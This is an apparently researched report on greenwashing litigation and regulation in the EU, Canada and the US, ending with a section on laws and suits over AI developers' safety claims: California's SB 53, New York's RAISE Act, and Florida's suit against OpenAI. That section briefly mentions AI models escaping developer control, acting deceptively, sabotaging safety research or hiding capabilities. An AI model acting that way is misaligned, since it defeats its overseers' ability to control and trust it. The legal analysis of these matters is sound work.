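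In Germany, private claimants do much of the enforcement. Simmons & Simmons' *New German rules on “green” advertising* explains that competitors and certain associations can sue under the country's unfair competition act. Public authorities also take action. In January 2023, at a Belgian authority's request, the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, forbade a German coach operator to tell Belgian consumers that coaches were the most environmentally friendly form of transport. It also objected that the operator sold passengers an offset without making clear how much carbon dioxide the offset covered. The agency later won in court.

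One of the first actions under the new rules is against Swiss International Air Lines. On 4 December 2026 Deutsche Umwelthilfe announced that it had demanded that Swiss give an undertaking, backed by a penalty, to stop advertising "CO2-neutral" flying and net-zero CO2 emissions by 2050. The group said Swiss relied on offset projects and alternative fuel. It had not announced a lawsuit, and its press release did not include a reply from the airline.

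The complaint is strongest where "CO2-neutral" depends on offsets. If Deutsche Umwelthilfe has described the advertising correctly, the claim is close to the Commission's example of a forbidden one, a flight that is "climate neutral" because the airline funds reforestation. If Swiss burns the alternative fuel in the aircraft the customer takes, any reduction comes from the flight itself and isn't an offset. Swiss would then have to explain the claim clearly and prove it, which would be hard for "CO2-neutral" unless the fuel eliminated nearly all of the flight's life-cycle emissions. The 2050 target falls under the rule on future claims, so that part of the complaint may depend on whether Swiss has the kind of public plan that rule requires.

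### The proposal to check claims before publication

The 2024 directive does not require advertisements to be approved before they appear. In March 2023 the Commission had proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, that would have required this. Before making an explicit environmental claim, a company would have had to gather evidence to a common standard and have an independent, accredited body check it. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, proposed letting member states exempt certain public labelling schemes from the check.

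The Parliament and the Council had each settled on a position by June 2024, but negotiations between them collapsed a year later. On 20 June 2025, three days before the planned third round of talks, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. Hogan Lovells' *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive* explains that the Commission objected to a Council amendment that would have extended the rules to 30 million micro-enterprises. Poland, which was negotiating for the member states, suspended the talks, and Italy withdrew its support.

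The size of the companies was only part of the dispute. DNV's *Green Claims Directive withdrawn* reports that negotiators from the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, had objected to the administrative burden and to approval in advance. DNV sells certification services, so it had a commercial interest in the proposal.

The proposal remained pending for more than a year. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, proposed withdrawing draft laws that had not won enough support. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counts 18 of them. The Austrian Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), confirms that the Green Claims Directive is among them. A formal step may remain, but companies have no reason to prepare for the law.

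WKÖ welcomed the withdrawal on behalf of Austrian retailers. Some claims would have needed a full life-cycle analysis, which takes a lot of data, time and money, and retailers would then have had to pay for an outside check and wait for the result. The chamber expected companies to drop their green claims or take products off the shelves. It considers the 2024 directive demanding enough.

The cost argument is strongest for small companies. A fee that a supermarket chain would barely notice could exceed what a village soap maker earns from the product. But companies would have dropped unsupported claims as well as good ones that were too expensive to prove, so some of the predicted silence would have been harmless or even useful. WKÖ does not estimate how many claims of each kind companies would have dropped.

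Environmental groups, including ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau, criticised the 2025 decision to withdraw the second law. According to Packaging Gateway, they said that up to 76% of products in the EU carry green claims and that more than half of these claims are misleading. The latter figure resembles one from a 2020 study for the Commission, which counted claims that were vague, misleading or unfounded. If that study is the source, the share of misleading claims may be smaller. The 2024 directive already restricts vague claims, so the groups' figure doesn't show how much the second law would have added.

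*Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) describes the EU's rules as half of a two-part system. Companies now know which unfounded claims to avoid, but when they make better claims, they have "no clear way of proving they're true". The criticism applies best to claims that depend on a method of calculation. A company that says it delivers by electric van needs much less guidance. But two shampoo makers can each honestly advertise a 30% smaller carbon footprint even if only one has counted the hot water customers use. Both must have evidence, but no general EU rule specifies which calculation to use.

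### Canada's attempt to regulate the proof

In June 2024 Canada's Parliament passed Bill C-59, which added two duties to the Competition Act, which covers misleading advertising. A company that advertises a product's environmental benefits must have based the claim on an "adequate and proper test". For claims about the business itself, such as a net-zero plan, the bill required "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". In both cases, the company has to prove that it complied. From June 2025, private parties such as campaign groups could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring a case.

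The Act did not list the methodologies that would count. Within days of the bill's passage, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, removed nearly everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new rules. Environmental groups replied that companies with good evidence had nothing to fear. Both could be right, because a company may have sound evidence and still not know whether a tribunal will recognise its method.

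In its November 2025 budget, the federal government accepted much of the industry's argument. It said parts of the rules were creating uncertainty for investors and causing some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Bill C-15, which followed, proposed deleting the words about internationally recognized methodology and ending private access to the Tribunal for these claims.

The bill did not change a Canadian company's basic duties to test a claim about a product and to hold adequate and proper substantiation for a claim about its business. Removing the reference to methodology gives companies more freedom to choose their evidence, but it doesn't clarify how much evidence is enough.

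## American suits by consumers, governments and investors

The United States has nothing like the EU's blacklist of green claims. Its laws forbid deception in general terms, and claimants attack one statement at a time. Many of them also have to prove something about themselves. Fossielvrij beat KLM without producing a single misled passenger, whereas an American passenger who sues an airline usually has to show that the claim influenced her and cost her money. (Dollar amounts below are US dollars.)

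What a claimant must prove depends on who is suing and under which law. Investors mostly sue under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, or Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files when it offers shares to the public.

| Claimant | Bought something? | Relied on the statement? | Lost money? | Must prove intent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
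| Consumer in California | Yes | Yes | Yes, often by overpaying | Usually not |
| State attorney general, under consumer law | No | No | No | Usually not |
| Investor under Rule 10b-5 | Yes, or sold | Yes, though courts often presume it | Yes | Yes, or recklessness |
| Investor under Section 11 | Yes, in the offering or traceable to it | Generally not | Yes, by a formula | No |
| SEC | No | No | No | Depends on the charge |

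A state attorney general can avoid the hardest parts of a consumer's case. The state can ask for an injunction and civil penalties without finding a customer who lost money or getting a judge's permission to represent a class. An arbitration clause in the customer's contract doesn't bind the state, because the state never agreed to it. But the attorney general still has to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. New York's first attempt against the meat company JBS failed on that point.

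### The Green Guides

The FTC, the federal consumer regulator, first issued its Green Guides on environmental advertising in 1992. In the 2012 version, it advises companies not to make unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers read so many meanings into them that hardly any company could support them all. It advises sellers of carbon offsets to use sound scientific and accounting methods, avoid selling the same emission cut twice, and disclose when a cut won't happen for two years or more. The FTC decided that it lacked a basis for advising on "sustainable".

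This advice is close to what the Amsterdam court applied to KLM, but it has much less legal force. The Guides set out how the FTC interprets the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, and they don't bind companies or courts. If a company ignores them, the FTC still has to prove that the advertisement was deceptive. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they sue under state law and cite the Guides as evidence of how people understand a claim. Some states give the Guides more weight. California, for example, gives companies a defence under its environmental advertising statute if their claims conform to the Guides.

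In December 2022 the FTC opened a review of the Guides and asked, among other things, whether it should turn them into binding rules.

### Delta's "carbon-neutral" flights

In February 2020 Delta Air Lines pledged to become the world's first carbon-neutral airline and to spend $1 billion over ten years to mitigate its emissions. It relied heavily on offsets. On 30 May 2023 Mayanna Berrin, a writer at Nickelodeon, sued Delta over the claim in federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Glendale woman's greenwashing lawsuit against Delta Air Lines* (2023). Delta said the suit had no legal merit and that the airline had moved away from offsets in March 2022.

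Delta first argued that the federal airline deregulation law, which stops states from regulating fares, routes and services, blocked Berrin's claims. The court disagreed in March 2024. It also accepted that she had a plausible case under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, as Climate Litigation Database's *Berrin v. Delta Air Lines Inc* records. Berrin alleged that the offset sellers had based their certifications on fraudulent projections of how much carbon the projects would save, and that Delta knew or should have known this. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the offsets were any good.

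The court did dismiss her claims under two other California statutes, because she wanted an injunction but hadn't said she meant to fly with Delta again. She amended her complaint to call herself a "longstanding and loyal Delta customer" who intended to buy more flights. In December 2024 the court allowed those claims, reasoning that she was harmed by being unable to trust what Delta told her. In her latest complaint, *Berrin v Delta Air Lines 3rd amended complaint* (2024), she proposes to represent Delta's customers nationwide or, failing that, those who live in California.

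By July 2026 the court had evidence as well as allegations, and this time it did not let Berrin seek an injunction. She had no current plans to fly with Delta, and the airline had replaced its carbon-neutral advertising with a goal of net zero by 2050, so she faced no imminent harm from the old claim. Her complaint didn't cover the new one. But the court allowed her to continue seeking damages, according to the Climate Litigation Database, because there was a genuine dispute over whether she had relied on the carbon-neutral claim and lost money on flights she bought in 2021 and 2022.

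Delta had also asked the court to strike a declaration by Berrin as a "sham", arguing that it contradicted her earlier sworn testimony about what she knew of the claim, what she took it to mean and whether she relied on it. The court refused because it found no clear contradiction. A consumer who sues over an advertisement can thus face detailed questioning about her thinking when she booked a flight years earlier.

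More than three years after Berrin sued, no court has decided whether "carbon-neutral airline" was misleading. It is also unclear whether she can represent anyone else. In October 2025, Delta opposed her request to certify a class, and the database listed no ruling on it by late November 2026. If the court refuses, she can continue alone, but her own loss is probably tiny compared with the cost of the case.

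### How a price premium works

Berrin got the flights she paid for, so she would struggle to justify a full refund. Consumers in her position usually argue that they paid a price premium, the difference between what a product cost with the misleading claim and what it would have cost without it.

Suppose an airline that calls itself carbon neutral sells a seat for $306, and economists estimate that the seat would have sold for $300 without that claim. The premium is $6. A passenger who bought five such seats lost $30, too little to justify an individual lawsuit. If the airline sold two million seats at that premium, the combined loss is $12 million, which makes a class action worth bringing.

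The theory suits class actions because everyone who bought at the higher price overpaid by the same amount, including passengers who didn't care about the climate. Passengers can still differ, though, because some may never have seen the claim. California courts can sometimes infer that a whole class relied on a statement if it was important enough, but the claimant must first show that the class was exposed to it.

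The $300 is hard to estimate. Experts often use surveys in which people choose between imaginary products that differ in price and features. These surveys measure how much people would be willing to pay for a feature, not how much extra they did pay. If the average passenger would pay $20 more for a carbon-neutral flight, but the airline has to match a rival's $300 fare on the same route, nobody has paid a premium.

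The same problem affects a figure from the suit against Tyson Foods, one of the largest American meat companies. According to the complaint, Tyson recognised that consumers would pay at least 24% more for environmentally friendly options. This is good evidence that green claims matter to shoppers, but it doesn't show that they were overcharged. Someone who would have paid $12.40 for a pack of "climate-smart" beef, but bought it for $10, the same price as ordinary beef, has no overcharge to recover.

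Berrin's complaint also accuses Delta of winning market share among environmentally concerned customers. A false claim can easily attract customers without raising fares. Delta would then have gained at the expense of its competitors, while its passengers paid the normal price. California law allows a consumer to sue if she would not have bought the product without the claim, but she still needs a way to measure her loss.

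### New York City against the oil companies

A government that sues under consumer law doesn't have to show that consumers paid a price premium. New York City sued Exxon, BP, Shell and their trade group, the American Petroleum Institute, in April 2021 under the city's consumer protection law. A judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, dismissed the case in *The City of New York vs. Exxon Mobil Corp. et al* (2025). The city appealed and lost on 8 October 2026.

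Climate Litigation Database's *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp* summarises the city's two accusations as "product greenwashing" and "corporate greenwashing". The first concerned the companies' advertisements promoting three lines of gasoline as having environmental benefits. The appeal court found it implausible that these advertisements had deceived anyone, because even the least sophisticated consumer would not believe that the fuels let people drive without producing significant emissions.

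The court also thought the city's case contradicted itself. The city assumed that almost everyone knows burning gasoline contributes to climate change, and the court could not see how people who knew this would be fooled by the advertisements.

I find this less convincing than the court did. A driver can know that gasoline warms the planet and still overestimate how much a better gasoline helps. If an advertisement leads drivers to expect a 20% cut in emissions and the real cut is 1%, knowing about climate change won't correct the mistake. The city made a similar argument when it complained that the companies had not quantified the reduction, but the court saw this as an attempt to recast the claim. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt Oil Companies' Emissions Claims Were Misleading* (2026) reports that one of the judges, David Friedman, had said at a hearing in April 2026 that the products might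 not "meaningfully reduce emissions but they do reduce emissions", and had asked why the statements weren't simply puffery.

In Europe, a small but real improvement would not have been enough to justify a vague claim, as the ruling on KLM's alternative fuel claims showed. The New York court instead put the burden on the city to explain what false belief the advertisements had created.

The second accusation was that the companies had exaggerated their investments in clean energy and the climate benefits of natural gas. The appeal court rejected this because the companies had not made the statements in connection with selling consumer goods or services, so it did not decide whether they were true. The Paris court had treated TotalEnergies' corporate publicity similarly.

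This part of the ruling may carry little weight elsewhere. The city had cited decisions from other states, but the court set them aside because it found New York City's law narrower than those states' laws. The court did not decide whether the city had sued too late, or whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, shielded the companies' statements. A claimant in another state could therefore still face a free-speech defence.

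The dispute was partly about whether courts should be involved. After the first dismissal, the American Petroleum Institute's general counsel told Claims Journal (2025) that climate policy was for Congress and "not a patchwork of courts". The city replied that companies that violate its consumer laws should be fully accountable. The city's limited point seems right, because a court can decide whether an advertisement misled drivers without setting a limit on emissions.

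### The settlements with JBS and Tyson

The two big American cases over the meat industry's net-zero claims ended in settlements. Campaigners have described both as victories, but one obtained much less than the other.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the American business of JBS, the world's largest meatpacker, in February 2024 over its commitment to be "net zero by 2040". According to Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*, James's investigation found that the company had neither calculated its total emissions nor developed a plan to reach the target, and that it planned to produce more meat. The case would have been strong under the Australian test, since a company that doesn't know its emissions will find it hard to show reasonable grounds for promising to eliminate them.

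The New York court dismissed the suit in January 2025 but allowed the state to try again. JBS had argued that "an ambition to achieve" something is unlikely to mislead consumers. The judge favoured that argument and thought a company more likely to mislead if it promises a specific result and takes no steps towards it, according to Jones Day's *New York Courts Shut Down Consumer Protection Claims Regarding Greenwashing* (2025). It helped that JBS had already removed language about "committing" to the target from its advertising.

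JBS and the state settled in autumn 2025. Advertising Law Updates' *New York Attorney General Obtains $1.1 Million Settlement* sets out the main terms:

- JBS pays $1.1 million to a Cornell University programme on soil health and climate-smart farming. The state agreed that this is not a civil penalty or fine.
- In statements to American consumers on its website, JBS presents net zero by 2040 as a "goal", and no longer as a "pledge" or "commitment".
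- If JBS mentions steps it is taking towards the goal, it has to specify them.
- The same standards apply to new net-zero statements for three years.

JBS, which denied wrongdoing, must also report on its compliance for those three years, according to PYMNTS's *JBS USA Settles with New York Attorney General for $1.1 Million* (2025).

The settlement doesn't require JBS to have a plan or to prove that the goal is achievable. A shopper may well get the same impression from "our goal is net zero by 2040" as from "we pledge". Softer wording of this kind was most of what New York obtained, though the courts that ruled against TotalEnergies and Vodafone gave those companies little credit for it.

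The Environmental Working Group, a non-profit, sued Tyson in September 2024 over the company's claims that it would reach net zero by 2050 and that it sold "climate-smart" beef. The group used a District of Columbia statute that lets public-interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers, so it didn't have to build a class of shoppers who had overpaid.

The complaint alleged that Tyson could not eliminate methane emissions from its cattle without eliminating the cattle, which produce the gas when they digest food. It also alleged that Tyson spent about $50 million on reducing its climate impact out of annual revenue of roughly $53 billion, or less than 0.1%, and about three times as much on advertising as on research. The low spending is stronger evidence against a claim to be making progress than against a target for 2050, because a company can spend little now and more later. The point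 about cattle is harder to answer, although a "net" zero target allows a company to offset emissions by removing carbon elsewhere.

Tyson agreed to stop making both claims. For five years it can't make new claims of the same kind unless an expert concludes that they have sufficient support, according to Earthjustice's *Tyson Foods Agrees to Stop Making 'Net-zero' and 'Climate-smart Beef' Claims*. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that represented the claimant, doesn't say who chooses the expert. The condition resembles the EU's requirement that an independent expert verify pledges about the future, but it is temporary and applies only to Tyson.

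Earthjustice also says that JBS "agreed to stop making unsubstantiated claims" about net zero. That overstates what New York obtained, since JBS can still advertise net zero as a goal without substantiating it. The difference may be partly because JBS had already won a dismissal when it negotiated, leaving the state with little leverage. Neither settlement establishes what the law requires.

### Vale and the dam at Brumadinho

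On 25 January 2019 a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The dam held back tailings, the wet and potentially toxic waste from mining. The mine's owner, Vale, is one of the world's largest iron ore producers, and its securities trade in New York. Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse.

In April 2022 the SEC sued Vale for misleading investors about the dam. Vale had told them in its sustainability reports and other public documents that it followed the "strictest international practices" to evaluate dam safety, and that 100% of its dams had been certified as stable. Most greenwashing cases concern environmental harm that builds up gradually, whereas Vale's investors wanted to know whether an engineered structure would hold.

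The second statement is especially interesting because it could be literally true. Vale did have a stability certificate for Brumadinho. The SEC (2022) alleged that the certificate was fraudulent, and that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and had known for years that the dam fell short of internationally recognised standards. Its complaint, as NYU Law's *SEC v. Vale S.A* quotes it, accused the company of several kinds of misconduct inside the safety process:

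- It used laboratory data it knew to be unreliable to obtain the stability declarations.
- It concealed important information from the auditors who assessed the dam.
- It disregarded accepted best practices and minimum safety standards.
- It removed auditors and firms who threatened its ability to get a declaration.

If these allegations are right, an investor who checked whether the dam had a certificate would have found one and still been misled. "Certified" suggests that someone independent looked at sound evidence and was free to refuse. Replacing an auditor can be innocent, but a company that replaces those likely to refuse will eventually find one who agrees, even if each auditor is honest. Suppose four out of five competent engineers would refuse to certify a dam. A company that keeps changing engineers until one signs can report that it has a certificate without mentioning that most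 of the engineers it asked refused.

"Strictest international practices" is less precise, and another company might have defended such a phrase as puffery. It was easier to test here because the SEC could compare the dam with recognised safety standards. Vale also used the phrase to tell investors how it evaluated safety, so evidence about the audits contradicted it directly. The SEC challenged Vale's claims about both its process and the result, whereas Active Super had promised a result.

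Vale had raised more than $1 billion in American debt markets while, according to the SEC's complaint, it was hiding the risk. The SEC also explained that investors would care because anyone buying Vale's bonds was lending to a company that could suddenly face enormous liabilities.

No court ruled on these allegations. SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) reports that Vale agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (giving up gains from the alleged breach) and interest. Like the fund managers that settled with the SEC over their ESG claims, Vale neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A judge entered the final judgment with Vale's consent on 11 April 2023, and it also forbids the company to violate the securities laws in future.

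Vale told investors that, under the settlement, the SEC would not oppose its request to dismiss every claim of fraudulent or reckless intent. The SEC did not mention this concession in its announcement. The concession is important because the SEC had originally alleged intentional concealment, and the settlement left only charges that it could prove without showing intent. Two of the provisions the SEC had cited, Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act, require only negligence.

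The case is therefore good evidence that the SEC treats a false safety claim in a sustainability report as a securities matter, and that a large company would pay a substantial sum to end such a suit, but it is weak evidence that the SEC could have proved fraud. It is also of limited value as a warning, because the SEC sued three years after the dam collapsed. Brazilian authorities had investigated by then, and the SEC thanked prosecutors there for their help.

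### Investors who sue for themselves

Courts generally don't let private investors sue under Section 17(a), the provision the SEC used. An investor who bought shares on the stock exchange normally relies on Rule 10b-5 instead, and has to prove that the company misled investors deliberately or recklessly.

The investor must also prove reliance and loss. Reliance is often easier to prove because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information. They therefore treat someone who bought at the market price as having relied indirectly on the company's statements, even if she never read them. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

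Loss is harder to prove, because the share price has to fall when the truth comes out or when the risk the company concealed occurs. Overpaying for the shares isn't enough. An investor who bought shares in a mining company at an inflated price and sold them a month before its dam collapsed has probably lost nothing, because the next buyer paid the inflated price too. If she still held them when the dam collapsed, the company might argue that the accident caused her loss, not its earlier statements, and she would answer that the collapse was the risk it had hidden.

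Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths as well as lies. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v Moab Partners* that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A mining company that never mentions dam safety may therefore have no liability under that part of the rule. But if it announces that all its dams are certified and omits that it dismissed auditors who refused certification, investors can challenge the announcement as misleading.

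Section 11 is much easier for claimants to use. It applies if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important false statement or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. The investor doesn't have to prove intent and usually doesn't have to prove reliance. The company is liable even if everyone who wrote the document believed it. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company doesn't have that defence.

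Section 11 also shifts the burden of proving what caused a loss from the investor to the company. Suppose a mining company sells shares to the public at $20, its offering documents falsely state that every dam has passed an independent inspection, and the shares are worth $12 when an investor sues. Damages start at the difference, $8 a share. The company can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it proves that $5 came from a drop in iron ore prices, the investor recovers $3. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would have to prove how much of the fall the false statement caused.

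The main limit is that an investor has to trace her shares to the registration statement she is challenging. This is fairly easy soon after a company's first public offering, when every share on the market may come from that offering. Tracing can become impossible once shares from other sources are trading.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. "We believe our dams are safe" might therefore be unlawful if the company's own engineers had just advised the opposite and it didn't disclose this.

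New York's Martin Act lets the state's attorney general bring securities fraud cases without proving intent or reliance. The state still lost a Martin Act case against Exxon at trial in 2019, over how the company had described its accounting for future climate costs. The judge ruled that the state had not proved that any important misstatement misled a reasonable investor.

### Predictions and the exception for first offerings

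In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, plans and goals. In a private suit, a company isn't liable if it identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also isn't liable if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, and proving recklessness isn't enough.

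The American rule is nearly the reverse of the Australian one, which made Santos produce evidence for its net-zero target. An American investor who sued a listed company over a similar target would first have to show that the company's warnings were inadequate. Those warnings need to be specific to the company, so a standard sentence about "risks and uncertainties" may not be enough.

The protection has several gaps. It covers only private suits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It doesn't cover statements about the present, such as "all our dams are certified", even when they appear next to a forecast. Section 27A of the Securities Act, which contains the protection for suits such as those under Section 11, excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", as does the parallel provision for Rule 10b-5. Both provisions protect only companies that already had to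 file regular reports with the SEC when they made the statement, so most private companies don't qualify before they list their shares.

A company is unusually exposed to investor suits when it goes public. Investors can sue under Section 11 over its registration statement without proving intent, they can often trace their shares to the offering, and the company can't use the statutory protection for forecasts. If it offers more shares a few years later, Section 11 applies again, but the company can then normally use that protection.

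The exclusion doesn't make a company liable for every forecast that fails. If the mining company wrote in its first offering documents that it expected to replace its oldest dam by 2030, and construction later fell five years behind, investors would still have to show that the statement was misleading at the time of the offering, for example because the company already knew the land was unsuitable. The company could also rely on a rule that courts developed before 1995, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. But a warning that construction "may face delays" would give little protection to a company whose engineers had already told it that they could not build there.

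## Laws and lawsuits aimed at AI safety statements

The general laws that New York used against JBS and the SEC used against Vale also apply to AI developers. Florida and California have sued OpenAI under their general laws over what it told the public about safety. California also has a newer statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), that forbids developers of the most powerful models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. No court is known to have decided yet whether an AI developer's safety claim was misleading. The closest tested cases involve AI washing, where regulators and investors have challenged claims about what a product can do.

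### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The Act's two bans on misleading statements are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented their safety framework or are complying with it.

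A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if its annual gross revenue is above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

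This definition leaves out most of what ordinary users complain about. A developer that falsely advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers doesn't break the first ban, even if many teenagers are harmed in separate incidents. Claimants have to challenge such claims under general consumer law.

The bans don't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. If its researchers tested this carefully and believed the result, the exception protects the company even if someone later proves them wrong. If the chief executive believed the claim but nobody had tested it, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. If the researchers ran good tests but hid the worst result, the company can't claim good faith.

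The exception therefore gives developers less protection than Rule 10b-5, under which investors must prove deliberate or reckless deception. It is closer to Australia's requirement of reasonable grounds, but it also requires honesty. A California Assembly analysis lists the exception among several changes that softened the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public. Developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

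Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the first ban faces no fine under the Act. Even for a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The total could be higher if a court counted each repetition of a statement as a separate violation, as Australian courts do, but the Act doesn't specify how to count violations.

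SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with the same penalty if they don't. Greenwashing law generally has no such requirement. A steelmaker usually breaks no law by abandoning a sincere net-zero pledge, but an AI developer can be fined for releasing a certain kind of model without a safeguard it had promised to add first. The developer can still lawfully weaken a promise shortly before it would have broken it, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

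### New York's equivalent and the federal position

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar provision. According to her office, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has been able to sue under it yet.

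In an executive order the same month, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the two Acts remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

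SB 53 was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI called on California to strengthen it. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026), and one expert thought stricter rules might also help the company by holding back competitors. If a court struck down SB 53, California would still have its general ban on deceptive business practices, which it used to sue OpenAI in November.

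### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first release it had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but had decided to activate the associated safeguards.

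The framework also calls for safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project read it as requiring these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this reading was wrong. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report. According to the report, the safeguards are necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

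A court would probably read the framework as its intended audience would, and might not accept a clarification that OpenAI issued only with the disputed release. Vanguard partly escaped liability because its product documents used the accurate word "companies" from the start. OpenAI is asking readers to add a condition that it says the framework didn't express clearly.

The ambiguity could help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading people about its compliance than against a charge of not following its framework. On the first charge, OpenAI can argue that it honestly and reasonably believed its own reading, so the good-faith exception applies. That exception covers only statements, and SB 53 has no equivalent for a company that fails to follow its framework because of an honest misunderstanding. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, a court could still set a low penalty on the ground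 that the violation wasn't serious.

So far this is an accusation by a watchdog, The Midas Project, which can't seek the penalty itself. The suit that California's attorney general later filed centres on a different incident.

### Florida v OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he accused them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Two of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rest mainly on what OpenAI told people.

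| Counts | Legal basis | What Florida objects to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| III | Deceptive practices, under the state's consumer statute | False assurances about safety, testing and ability, and missing warnings |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | The claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| I and II | Unfair and unconscionable practices, under the same statute | Mostly how OpenAI designed and offered ChatGPT, but also false claims about it |
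| IV | Unfair practices, under the same statute | Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | Poor design, testing and warnings |
| VII and VIII | Product liability | A defective design and a failure to warn users |
| X | Public nuisance | The combined effect on public health and safety |

OpenAI could lose Florida's product-liability counts even if it had never called ChatGPT safe. To prove a design defect, Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have designed it differently. For the deception count, Florida must show a representation or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida cites the missing warnings in both parts of the case, because failing to disclose a danger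 can make a product defective and its advertising misleading.

Florida treats users' data as a form of payment, which brings people who use ChatGPT for free within the consumer statute. The state also doesn't have to show that anyone paid a price premium, as Delta's passenger must in California. It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which require it to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

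#### The assurances that Florida calls false

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety "is thus core to our mission" and its advertising claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how thoroughly it tests its models. A court could check some of these statements much more easily than others.

OpenAI's mission statement is the vaguest of the statements Florida challenges. Florida tries to contradict it with evidence about the company's priorities, including a remark by Jan Leike, who led a safety team there until 2024, that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI could reply that a company can regard safety as central and still disappoint its safety staff. An American court might well call the phrase puffery, though a European court would be more likely to ask OpenAI what it meant.

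"Helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to test, because "by default" suggests that the protection works without anyone switching it on. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check, and that parents received alerts only in limited situations, and only if they had linked their account to their child's. OpenAI can argue that "helps" is not a guarantee. It can also cite the age-prediction system it announced in January 2026, which is meant to apply extra protections to accounts that seem to belong to minors. A court would need to know how often that system recognised teenagers and what it did for them.

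The allegation about testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. According to Florida, OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google was due to release a competing model, cut months of testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". Florida alleges that the company represented its testing as "adequate". Internal schedules could disprove a statement to customers that OpenAI had completed a particular set of tests, but whether a week of testing was adequate depends on what the testers did.

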